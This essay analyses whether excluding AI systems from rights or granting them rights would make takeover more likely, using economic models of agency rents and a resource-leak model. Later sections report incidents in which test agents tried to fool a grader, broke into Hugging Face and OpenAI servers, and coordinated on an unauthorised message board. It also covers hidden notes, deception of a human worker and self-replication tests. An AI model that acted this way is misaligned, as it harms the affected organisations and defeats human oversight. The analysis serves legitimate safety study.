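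One critic compared giving AI systems rights to keep them from taking power to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Whatever the law allows, some systems will gain by secretly breaking it. Suppose a system that owns property could double its wealth by releasing a dangerous virus, with a 40% chance that the authorities catch it and take everything. On average, releasing the virus would leave it with 1.2 times its original wealth.

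Barnett answered that people with very different aims mostly live together peacefully because laws and institutions make it in their interest to cooperate. He also expected the threat of a severe human backlash to deter such an attack in the near future. Later, when people had little influence, he thought AI systems would have less reason to harm them. The critic replied that institutions work partly because nearly everyone cares about social norms and what others think, and that a legal system would be much harder to maintain if its police officers and judges also broke the law whenever doing so benefited them.

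Barnett's proposal would remove one reason for AI systems to hide what they want. It would not make them honest about goals that the law still forbade, so people would still need ways to detect misconduct.

### Companies run by AI systems

A court has to know which AI system it is dealing with before it can grant or take away that system's property. This is hard when one system runs as many copies that share a task and then disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose to solve this with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and people own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public record would identify its human owners.

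The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital key, which the manager could use to issue limited permissions to other systems. For example, it might let one copy inspect a network and another spend up to $100. The law would treat every action taken with these credentials as the company's own, so nobody would have to decide how many separate AI systems were involved.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to discipline the systems because they need computing power to achieve anything, and the company would own that computing power. A manager that shared its key carelessly could lose the company's assets to a system with different goals. Court damages would leave the company with less to spend, and badly run companies would eventually go bankrupt. The human owners could normally lose only what they had invested.

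The A-corp keeps the human ownership in Grace's scenario but, unlike that scenario, grants AI systems some standing. The systems might still receive nothing for themselves. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful companies might instead pay the AI managers "salaries", meaning permission to use some assets for the managers' own goals. Without such payments, an A-corp would make it easier to trace harm to an owner but would do little to remove the motive for rebellion that Salib and Goldstein describe.

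### Wealth as a means of taking power

All these proposals could give AI systems the private resources that Grace's systems lacked. A rich system could buy computing power, weapons and political influence, or invest its money to have more to spend later. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if those rights helped a moderately powerful system become so strong that it neither feared war with humans nor gained from trade with them. Legal rights would not restrain such a system, because it could ignore the courts and take what it wanted.

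Salib and Goldstein answer that, in their model, a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. This reply holds only if the model is right about how such a system would behave and what would happen. If the system would have stayed obedient, or attacked and failed, giving it wealth adds a new danger. Salib and Goldstein also recognise that delay has a drawback, because humans might have won the earlier conflict and learned from it.

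To keep rights from having this effect, they would pair those rights with duties. The law could bar AI systems from buying weapons or influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. Fines could deter systems that own property, because they would have something to lose. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than humans. These measures would work only while the state could still collect the fines and protect the emergency system.

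Even a lasting peace might leave people with little. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from war and prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. If the AI systems instead had a 90% chance of winning, they would expect 72% from war and humans would expect 8%. Both sides would then prefer peace only if it gave humans between 8% and 28%. Humanity could avoid a war and still undergo what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

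Arbel and colleagues respond to a similar worry about A-corps. They point out that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few firms that own the technology. People could tax A-corps, share out the money, and vote to keep AI out of critical sectors. But Kulveit and colleagues' concern about states that don't rely on their citizens for revenue would apply here too.

### Means and motive

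Exclusion reduces what AI systems can do to take power, but it may give them more reason to try. Which effect matters more depends partly on how capable they are, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Systems | Policy | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | Exclusion | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Less capable | Rights | 10% | 20% | 2% |
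| More capable | Exclusion | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| More capable | Rights | 10% | 60% | 6% |

Giving AI systems rights makes them less likely to attempt to take power, but makes any attempt more dangerous, whether the systems are more or less capable. Excluding less capable systems is safer because nearly all their attempts would then fail. With more capable systems, exclusion doesn't stop enough attempts from succeeding to offset the stronger motive it creates.

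The balance also depends on the systems' goals. Wages might satisfy a system with modest goals, but a system that aimed to control everything could use them to prepare a takeover. A system with no goals beyond its assigned work would not object to exclusion or plan to escape it, so paying it would create a large store of wealth without improving safety.

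## How much an owned and unpaid system can keep for itself

An AI system in the exclusion scenario receives no wages, so anything it accumulates through ordinary work must come from what its owner fails to notice. Economists study such gains as part of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. For example, a caretaker who is paid for a full day but goes home at noon earns an agency rent.

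### Hanson's challenge to Christiano

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Robin Hanson used this research to argue against Christiano's scenario of gradual loss of control. He read Christiano as claiming that agency rents and losses would become enormous as AI systems grew more capable. Hanson thought it more plausible that they grow in proportion to how much people do through agents. If people do twice as much through agents and get twice the value, they also lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and the agents gain about twice the rent.

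Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the rents these agents earn still tend to be modest. In Hanson's summary, delegation becomes harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. He doesn't include greater intelligence among these factors. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

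Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse, on average, with cleverer ones. William Marshal, one of the ablest soldiers of his time, governed England for the nine-year-old Henry III from 1216, won a civil war for him and left him secure on the throne. Edward V, by contrast, became king at 12 in 1483, and within three months his uncle Richard, the Lord Protector, had taken the crown. But Richard had royal blood, land and soldiers, all of which an excluded AI system would lack. His case shows the danger of delegating to someone who already has the means to seize power, rather than to someone clever.

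When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed the dispute in 2020, Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems used them to build up influence until they had more than people did. Most of the harm would then happen after the job was over, outside the relationship that economists model. The agency rent would not measure that harm, because it includes only the surplus an AI system gets from the job.

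Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would need rents to get rich. Hanson compared owned systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. Both are close to Grace on this point, since a system without rents would stay poor however much its work was worth.

Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing models are very informative about agents far more capable than their principals. They searched for a long time and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In one exception, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-term results by making later ones worse. The worker does this and the employer suffers, but this result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

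Hanson replied that people could dismiss any theory by pointing to its unproven assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly. He is right that a missing model isn't evidence of danger. But models in which both sides reason perfectly can't show what happens when one side reasons much better, so they give little support to the claim that cleverer agents are no more of a problem.

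Hanson's own list of factors is more informative, but the factors have opposing effects for AI. Owners can easily replace one copy of a system with another, which should lower rents, but copies might also coordinate easily, which should raise them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites research in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in the laboratory and in real markets. The extra profit goes to the sellers who use the algorithms, so this is evidence that software can coordinate without being instructed to, but not that it can keep the proceeds.

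### Why poor monitoring should yield a rent

Carlier and Davidson first wrote that imperfect monitoring and diverging interests would give agents some rent. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI risk, asked why, since many agents competing for a job should bid against each other until no rent is left. He also pointed to a lecture with a model in which agents earn no rent despite hidden effort and diverging interests.

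Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could". Davidson explained that a principal who saw everything could punish shirking, and he referred Wei Dai to a textbook, Laffont and Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001). His explanation shows why perfect monitoring removes rents, but not why imperfect monitoring creates them, which also requires a limit on how much the principal can take from the agent when a job fails.

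In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use the example of a gold miner whose employer can see how much gold he finds but not how hard he worked. With a fixed wage he has no reason to work hard, so the employer offers a bonus for a good find. They argue that the same reasoning applies when one AI system hands out tasks to others, because it sees their answers but not everything they read or computed to reach them.

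Suppose a job either succeeds or fails. Working hard costs the agent *k* and raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The principal pays a bonus *b* after a success and nothing after a failure, and cannot fine the agent. An agent that works hard can expect *p*₁*b* − *k*, and one that doesn't can expect *p*₀*b*. The agent therefore works hard only if

*p*₁*b* − *k* ≥ *p*₀*b*, which means *b* ≥ *k* ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

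If the principal pays the smallest bonus that satisfies this condition, the agent's expected gain after subtracting the cost of effort is

*p*₁*k* ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *k* = *p*₀*k* ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

This amount, called the rent, equals what a lazy agent could expect to collect by luck, because a principal who wants effort has to offer at least as much as the agent would get by being lazy.

The size of the rent depends heavily on how often a job succeeds without effort. Let *k* = 10 and *p*₁ = 0.9. If a lazy agent succeeds 60% of the time, the bonus has to be 33.33. The agent expects 30 in pay, spends 10 on effort and keeps a rent of 20. If a lazy agent succeeds only 10% of the time, a bonus of 12.50 is enough and the rent is 1.25. The rent is smaller in the second case because the result is much better evidence of whether the agent worked.

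In the example with the rent of 20, the principal could also get the agent to work hard by offering a bonus of 13.33 for success and imposing a fine of 20 for failure. The agent would then expect a net payment of 10, which covers its effort and leaves no rent. So hidden effort need not give the agent any rent if the principal can impose such fines and the agent doesn't mind the risk.

Competition doesn't remove the rent in this model. Another agent might promise to work hard for a bonus of 20. Once hired, it would expect 18 − 10 = 8 from working hard and 12 from being lazy, so the principal should not believe the promise. The agent could make its promise believable by paying a deposit of 20 that it would lose if it failed, but an agent without property has nothing to deposit.

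The rent is still limited, because the principal can choose not to pay for effort. Suppose that success is worth 60 to the principal and that a lazy agent succeeds 60% of the time. Effort would add 18 to the expected value and cost the agent only 10, but the principal would have to pay 30 for it. The principal does better by paying nothing and accepting poorer work. It then gets less than it could have and the agent gains nothing, a kind of loss that Hanson calls agency failure.

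A more capable agent can raise or lower the rent. Suppose a system is so capable that the job succeeds 90% of the time when it barely tries and 99% of the time when it tries hard. If trying hard still costs 10, the rent is 100, but the owner would pay for the extra effort only if a success were worth more than about 1,200, and would otherwise settle for 90%. If the job has also become so easy that trying hard costs 1, the rent is 10. The formula therefore gives no general reason to expect rents either to grow very large or to stay small as agents become more capable.

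### An agent that owns nothing

For an AI system, the cost of effort, *k*, is whatever progress toward its own goals the system gives up by doing the owner's work properly. If it has no goals of its own, *k* is zero and so is the rent. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, but developers might be able to design AI agents that have no wish to shirk and so don't need to be monitored for it. They add that nobody can be sure what a trained system is trying to achieve, because training leaves its goals opaque. A tireless system could therefore still spend some of its effort on something the owner didn't ask for.

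Courts couldn't fine an excluded system. Hadfield and Koh note that the law would have to let AI systems hold assets in their own names before they could pay damages themselves. The owner can still punish a system by retraining it or switching it off.

If the system wants to keep running, the threat of being switched off works like a fine. In the example with the rent of 20, a penalty after each failure that the system considered at least as bad as losing 33.33 would make it work hard without any bonus. A human worker would refuse such terms, but an owned system can't resign, so its owner can in principle push its gain below zero. This makes ownership harsher than any contract in the standard models.

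A penalty deters an AI system only if the system cares about it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and confinement may not deter them. Developers could try to make systems care about these things, but a system that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Owners may also hesitate to stop a system if stopping it would be very expensive. A system with thousands of identical copies might not mind losing one.

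Retraining is different because it is meant to change the system's goals. If it succeeds, the conflict disappears and the system collects no rent. But developers retrain a system on the results they can see. If a lazy attempt looks as good as a careful one 60% of the time, retraining will often reward the lazy attempt.

Many failures of AI agents produce no rent. Kolt observes that the problem is often a lack of competence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about a company's policies, which harms the company without benefiting the agent. In other cases the conflict is between two groups of people. A comment below *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which shopping agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their customer's aims. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, which suggests that the customer's aims conflicted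 with the developer's choices at least as much as with any goal of the system's own.

### Computing time in place of wages

Carlier and Davidson thought the lack of wages would make little difference to the models, because something else that AI systems need, such as computing power, could take the place of money. An owner has to supply some computing power to get any work done, and the rent would be any extra that the system could use for its own purposes.

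Suppose an owner allows 1,000 hours of computing for a job that needs 900. The system might use the other 100 hours on a project of its own, and the owner would see only that the job was finished within budget. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that many current contracts for AI agents charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A customer who pays this way can see how many tokens a job used but may not know how many it needed. Payment for any excess goes to the firm that owns the system and sells the service, so the system itself gains only if it uses the extra computing for its own purposes.

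A system can't save computing time the way it could save money. To accumulate anything, it would have to turn spare hours into something that lasts, such as a program, a hidden file or the trust of a person who might later help it. Carlier and Davidson note that some systems will be switched off after each run, which would limit how much they could carry forward. Hadfield and Koh describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude, expecting developers to wipe its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Such notes would be of little use unless a later instance found them and acted on them.

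Owners might also let a system keep something on purpose. Carlier and Davidson suggested studying slaves who earned rents, and ancient Rome had many. Roman masters often allowed skilled slaves who ran shops or managed businesses to control a fund called a *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the master, but in practice some slaves used it to buy their freedom. Masters allowed this because they could not watch every sale, and sharing the profits gave the slave a reason to earn a profit. An owner of AI systems who found a job hard to check might give a system a budget to use as it liked. The system would then have some private resources even though the law still treated it as property.

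### Influence carried in the work

A system could also keep influence through its work, which usually lasts longer than the job. Developers train new models partly on material that older models produced, so a trait passed on through that material could outlast the older system.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the material has nothing to do with the trait. Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them (the set-up is described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The student sometimes picked up the preference for cats, though it had never seen the instruction and an owner who read the numbers would have seen nothing wrong with them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect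 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that handle images as well as text. Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, but *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites later work in which biases passed between different model families.

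Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The students picked up the preference weakly or not at all when the add-on was very small or very large, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were retrained. The effect also depended on the instructions that opened each conversation. In one experiment on wolves, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, compared with 8.9% before training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%. OpenAI doesn't publish details of how it fine-tunes models for customers, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation holds for GPT-4o.

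A system would face serious obstacles to passing its goals to its successors this way. It would need to know that developers would train on its output, and roughly how. Its goals would also have to survive training on much other material. The experiments show that owners can't rule out such transfers by reading the data, but they don't show that a system could cause them at will.

Influence could also spread through the choices AI systems make for people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour an option because of its position. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written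 what. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the AI-written description.

| Writer of the AI description | Item | Human choices | Model choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is largest for products, where the human judges mostly preferred the human-written text and the models mostly preferred the AI-written text. But only six people judged each set of items, so the human percentages are rough.

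Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models might prefer a certain style, or better writing, without recognising that an AI had written the text. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that professionals had probably written many of the human descriptions, and that the study counted only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeded that of human judges. They accepted that style might explain the result. Even so, good style would be a poor reason to think one product better than another, and people who wrote differently would still lose sales.

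The models don't seem to favour their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the study. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked AI text in general (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data would probably have revealed a preference of about 3.4 points or more. Every model liked GPT-4's product descriptions, which looks more like a shared taste than a preference for text written by copies of itself.

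Neither line of research shows AI systems planning to gain power. Researchers gave the teacher its love of cats, and nothing suggests that the models recommending products were trying to help other AI systems. Laurito and colleagues also tested early models that developers have long since replaced. In the exclusion scenario, the extra sales would go to the people and firms that used AI to write their advertisements. Laurito and colleagues call the cost to everyone else a "gate tax", since people might have to pay for AI writing help to be considered at all. AI systems would gain only if they controlled some of the money, or if the favoured text moved decisions towards goals of their own.

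### A model of the long run

Whether small gains add up depends on what happens to them afterwards. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it makes no forecast. Let *a* be the share of all resources that AI systems direct to ends their owners don't have, so that people direct the remaining 1 − *a*. Three rates change this share:

- The **leak**, *s*, is the fraction of human-directed resources that passes each year to the systems' own ends. Rents would add to it, and so would unauthorised access to money or computers.
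- The **recovery rate**, *c*, is the fraction of system-directed resources that people find and take back each year.
- The **growth advantage**, *d*, is how much faster system-directed resources grow each year than human-directed ones.

Together they give

d*a*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *a*) − *c*·*a* + *d*·*a*(1 − *a*),

where the left-hand side is the yearly change in the systems' share. The last term is small at first, because there is little to grow. With a growth advantage of 10%, it adds about 0.1 percentage points a year when the systems have 1% of resources, and 0.9 points when they have 10%.

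The share eventually settles where the three terms cancel out:

| Leak | Recovery rate | Growth advantage | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 10% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The systems' final share of resources depends mostly on whether people recover resources faster than the systems' growth advantage adds to them. If they do, the share stays low. Otherwise it climbs to a high level, even from a tiny leak. With a growth advantage of 10%, raising the recovery rate from 5% to 12% reduces the final share from 51% to 4%.

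The size of the leak, which Hanson and Christiano argued about, matters much more when recovery is faster than growth. Doubling the leak then doubles the final share, from 3% to 6%. When growth is faster, doubling the leak raises the share only from 51% to 52%.

A smaller leak slows the growth of the systems' share. Starting from nothing, with a growth advantage of 10% and no recovery, the share passes half in about 46 years. With a leak a tenth as large, it takes about 69 years. Recovery also slows the growth. At a recovery rate of 5%, the share reaches 10% after about 38 years and 25% after about 62.

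Without a growth advantage, a leak of 0.1% a year would take almost 700 years to bring the systems' share to half, even if people never recovered anything. Christiano's answer to Carlier and Davidson, that ordinary rents are enough, therefore depends on whether the systems can make what they keep grow faster than human resources. They might, because people spend much of their income on living, while a system could reinvest nearly everything. But resources that have to stay hidden are hard to invest well, because a system couldn't borrow against them openly or sue a partner who cheated it. If secrecy made them grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly than human resources, with a yearly leak of 0.1% and a yearly recovery rate of 5%, the systems' share would settle near 1.4%.

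### What the four views dispute

Grace's argument is mainly about the growth advantage. If power comes from having a place in society, resources outside society should grow slowly, so *d* would be close to zero or negative. A moderate recovery rate would then keep the systems' share small as long as the exclusion lasted.

Jenner and Treutlein would object to treating the rates as constants. They expect AI systems to keep getting more capable, which would make hidden resources harder to find and let those resources grow faster. If a recovery rate of 12% had held the systems' share at 4% for decades and the systems then learned to evade recovery completely, their share would pass half about 29 years later, given the same leak and a growth advantage of 10%. The decades of successful recovery would have given little warning of this. The commenter who compared AI systems with soldiers would reply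 that people's methods of recovery can improve too, in which case *c* might rise along with *d*.

Christiano and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, both raise a problem with *a*. The model counts resources as human-directed unless they serve a system's own ends, but an owner can hold property without steering what it does. The shipping company whose owner hears only good news would still count as directed by her. People also have to notice that something is missing before they can recover it. They could lose control even if the systems' share stayed at 3%, because measurements or competitive pressure that nobody had chosen would direct much of the rest.

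Salib and Goldstein would question whether a smaller share is always safer. If people paid AI systems 1% of all resources each year and let them keep it, the AI systems' share would pass half in about 69 years, even without a growth advantage. Salib and Goldstein might accept that outcome if both sides stayed at peace, but the model has no term for conflict and treats the leak and the recovery rate as independent. By their argument, a higher recovery rate could make an AI system more likely to attempt a takeover, even though it would leave the system fewer resources for the attempt.

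## Whether systems can obtain what they are not given

The leak in the model includes what a system skims from its work and what it takes without permission. In the exclusion scenario, AI systems are denied information, money, legal capacity and positions of power, and their owners also decide how much computing power they get. An owner can easily refuse to pay a system, but stopping it from learning is much harder.

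### Information

Grace was unsure whether AI systems would learn the things people pick up by living in a society, but thought they would probably have access to the same sources of knowledge if people gave them the same opportunities. Firms now routinely give AI systems such opportunities. An agent that writes software for a company can read the company's code, its records of past mistakes, and messages in which staff explain why they do things a certain way.

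METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. These agents did a significant amount of the companies' engineering, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and where progress was easy to check they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. This fits Grace's distinction, because people learn these skills largely by dealing with other people, although developers might be able to teach the skills to agents in training.

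A firm that shows an agent its files for a job can't easily stop the agent from using what it reads for something else. However, an agent without lasting memory will lose most of that information when the job ends.

Written information can also mislead a system that has nobody to ask. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to do in the intended way. Some of the agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the marking program would check how they got each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

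Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers immediately and received full marks, which a new employee would have learned by asking a colleague.

### Money and legal capacity

An AI system can't open a bank account, but a person can hold money for it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Someone then created a cryptocurrency based on the chatbot's jokes, people sent coins to the chatbot, and within weeks the chatbot's holdings were worth over $1 million on paper. Andy Ayrey, who built the chatbot, controlled the money. He said he planned to set up a foundation to look after it until AI systems could own property.

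Some people will help an AI system without being paid. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again six months later. GPT-4o did not organise the protest, but the episode shows that a system can have human supporters its owner did not choose.

A system could also deceive its helpers. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model told a worker on an odd-jobs website that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep software out. The researchers running the test had given the model a good deal of help.

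An AI system that relies on a human proxy to hold its money has very little protection. It can't sue a proxy who keeps the money, or prove in court that the money was meant for it. It would have some influence over a proxy who expected to earn more by staying loyal, but almost none over one who already had enough to retire on. It could limit its losses by dividing the money among many proxies, but then more people could expose the system.

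Under company law, an AI system might need a human proxy only to found a company. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in the United States a person could found a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it with no members. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and it is disputed whether the founding agreement could override this. Such a company would have no human owner, unlike the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose.

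AI systems can hold money more easily than they can earn it. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked for them, and its funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Later models mostly stopped losing money, although journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded one to give away its inventory.

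Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, also tests models on a simulated year of running a vending machine. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in this test. Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, and the office shop relied on people to stock its shelves. AI developers' large revenues show that the systems' work is worth far more than these sums. An excluded system's main difficulty is therefore getting customers to pay it instead of its owner.

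### Computing power

AI systems need computing power to run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills a system would need to copy itself onto machines its owner does not control. These include renting a server, obtaining a model's weights and keeping the copy running. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute ran the tests in controlled settings and cautioned that success there does not mean a model could copy itself under real-world conditions.

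Success rates on separate steps also overstate the chance of completing the whole process. A system with an independent 60% chance of completing each of five steps would complete all five about 8% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but on a real network each failure might alert someone. The institute's researchers reported in 2025 that models in the tests could rent servers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. A human proxy could pass the identity checks for them.

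In early 2026, METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

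The companies could withdraw from METR's assessment without public notice and remove confidential information from the report. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. It still stands by its conclusions.

A rogue deployment inside a company would use computers that the company already paid for. A system running outside the company would have to find the money for computers itself. If a server able to run a large model costs $20 an hour, the $7,500 that Claude made in its simulated year would pay for 375 hours, or about 16 days. Programming would pay better, but the system would then compete with its owner, who can offer the same work openly and sign contracts. Breaking into other people's computers would avoid the cost.

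### Break-ins in 2026

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, about 700 of the agents taking OpenAI's test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. Some agents then broke into OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when OpenAI detected them, though none of these actions improved the agents' test scores.

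On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April.

The agents at OpenAI seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to get past the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied was not trying to break things and behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

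| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the marking program | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

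The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or login details come closest to seeking power in Carlsmith's sense, because these are useful for many purposes. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. This is some evidence that intelligent agents will pursue power because it is useful, a claim Thorstad thought others had not supported well enough. It is not evidence that they would pursue power until humans were disempowered.

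An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test has gained access, but it has no reason to keep that access after passing unless it also has long-term goals of its own. These agents never reached the point where such goals would have changed their behavior. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those noticed that their access was gone and simply waited for it to return.

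A few months before the July attack, a METR assessment found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The attack was far larger than most earlier incidents, but it does not clearly contradict this finding, since nearly all the agents in the sample were trying to learn about the marking program.

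The attack was still a leak in the model's sense, because for a few days Hugging Face's servers and data were used for purposes that neither company had chosen. People quickly recovered control of the servers, but copied data is harder to recover because deleting one copy does not remove the others.

OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that deployed systems are much less likely to behave this way. But if there were also 100 times as many agents, the expected number of break-ins would be about the same.

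### Whether many systems act as one

Karnofsky assumed that the copies in his argument would work together. OpenAI had meant the agents in its test to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that one of them had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. Of these agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but many of the others were not running when it began to grow quickly. Of the 533 agents active on the board at that time, more than 90% joined.

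Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If it launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6% of the total. The high participation rate therefore shows how agents behaved after finding the group, not how many agents in a large population would form one.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages. One agent that was running out of time sent its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

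Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. A coordinator would ask an agent near the end of its budget to volunteer, and sometimes pressured it. Wijk and colleagues did not find agents trying to free-ride. Human conspirators rarely make such sacrifices for one another, but many of the volunteers already thought they had no chance of passing, so they had little to lose.

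It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from shared weights. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes this training also led them to cooperate in situations where it had not allowed teamwork. The agents also faced the same obstacle. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that could complete their own tasks would have had much less reason to look for help.

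A company's agents normally work on many different jobs. About 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, far more than attacked Hugging Face. Having so many agents makes it more likely that some will meet the same obstacle, but it doesn't give them all a common aim.

#### Conflict and trust

The agents in the OpenAI group often worked together badly. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, but they signed only 429 messages.

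The agents also trusted one another too readily. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because it recognised that nobody had given it permission. A second agent then told it to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this message as authorisation. Such trust helps a group act quickly, but it could also let a human investigator mislead the group by posting as a member.

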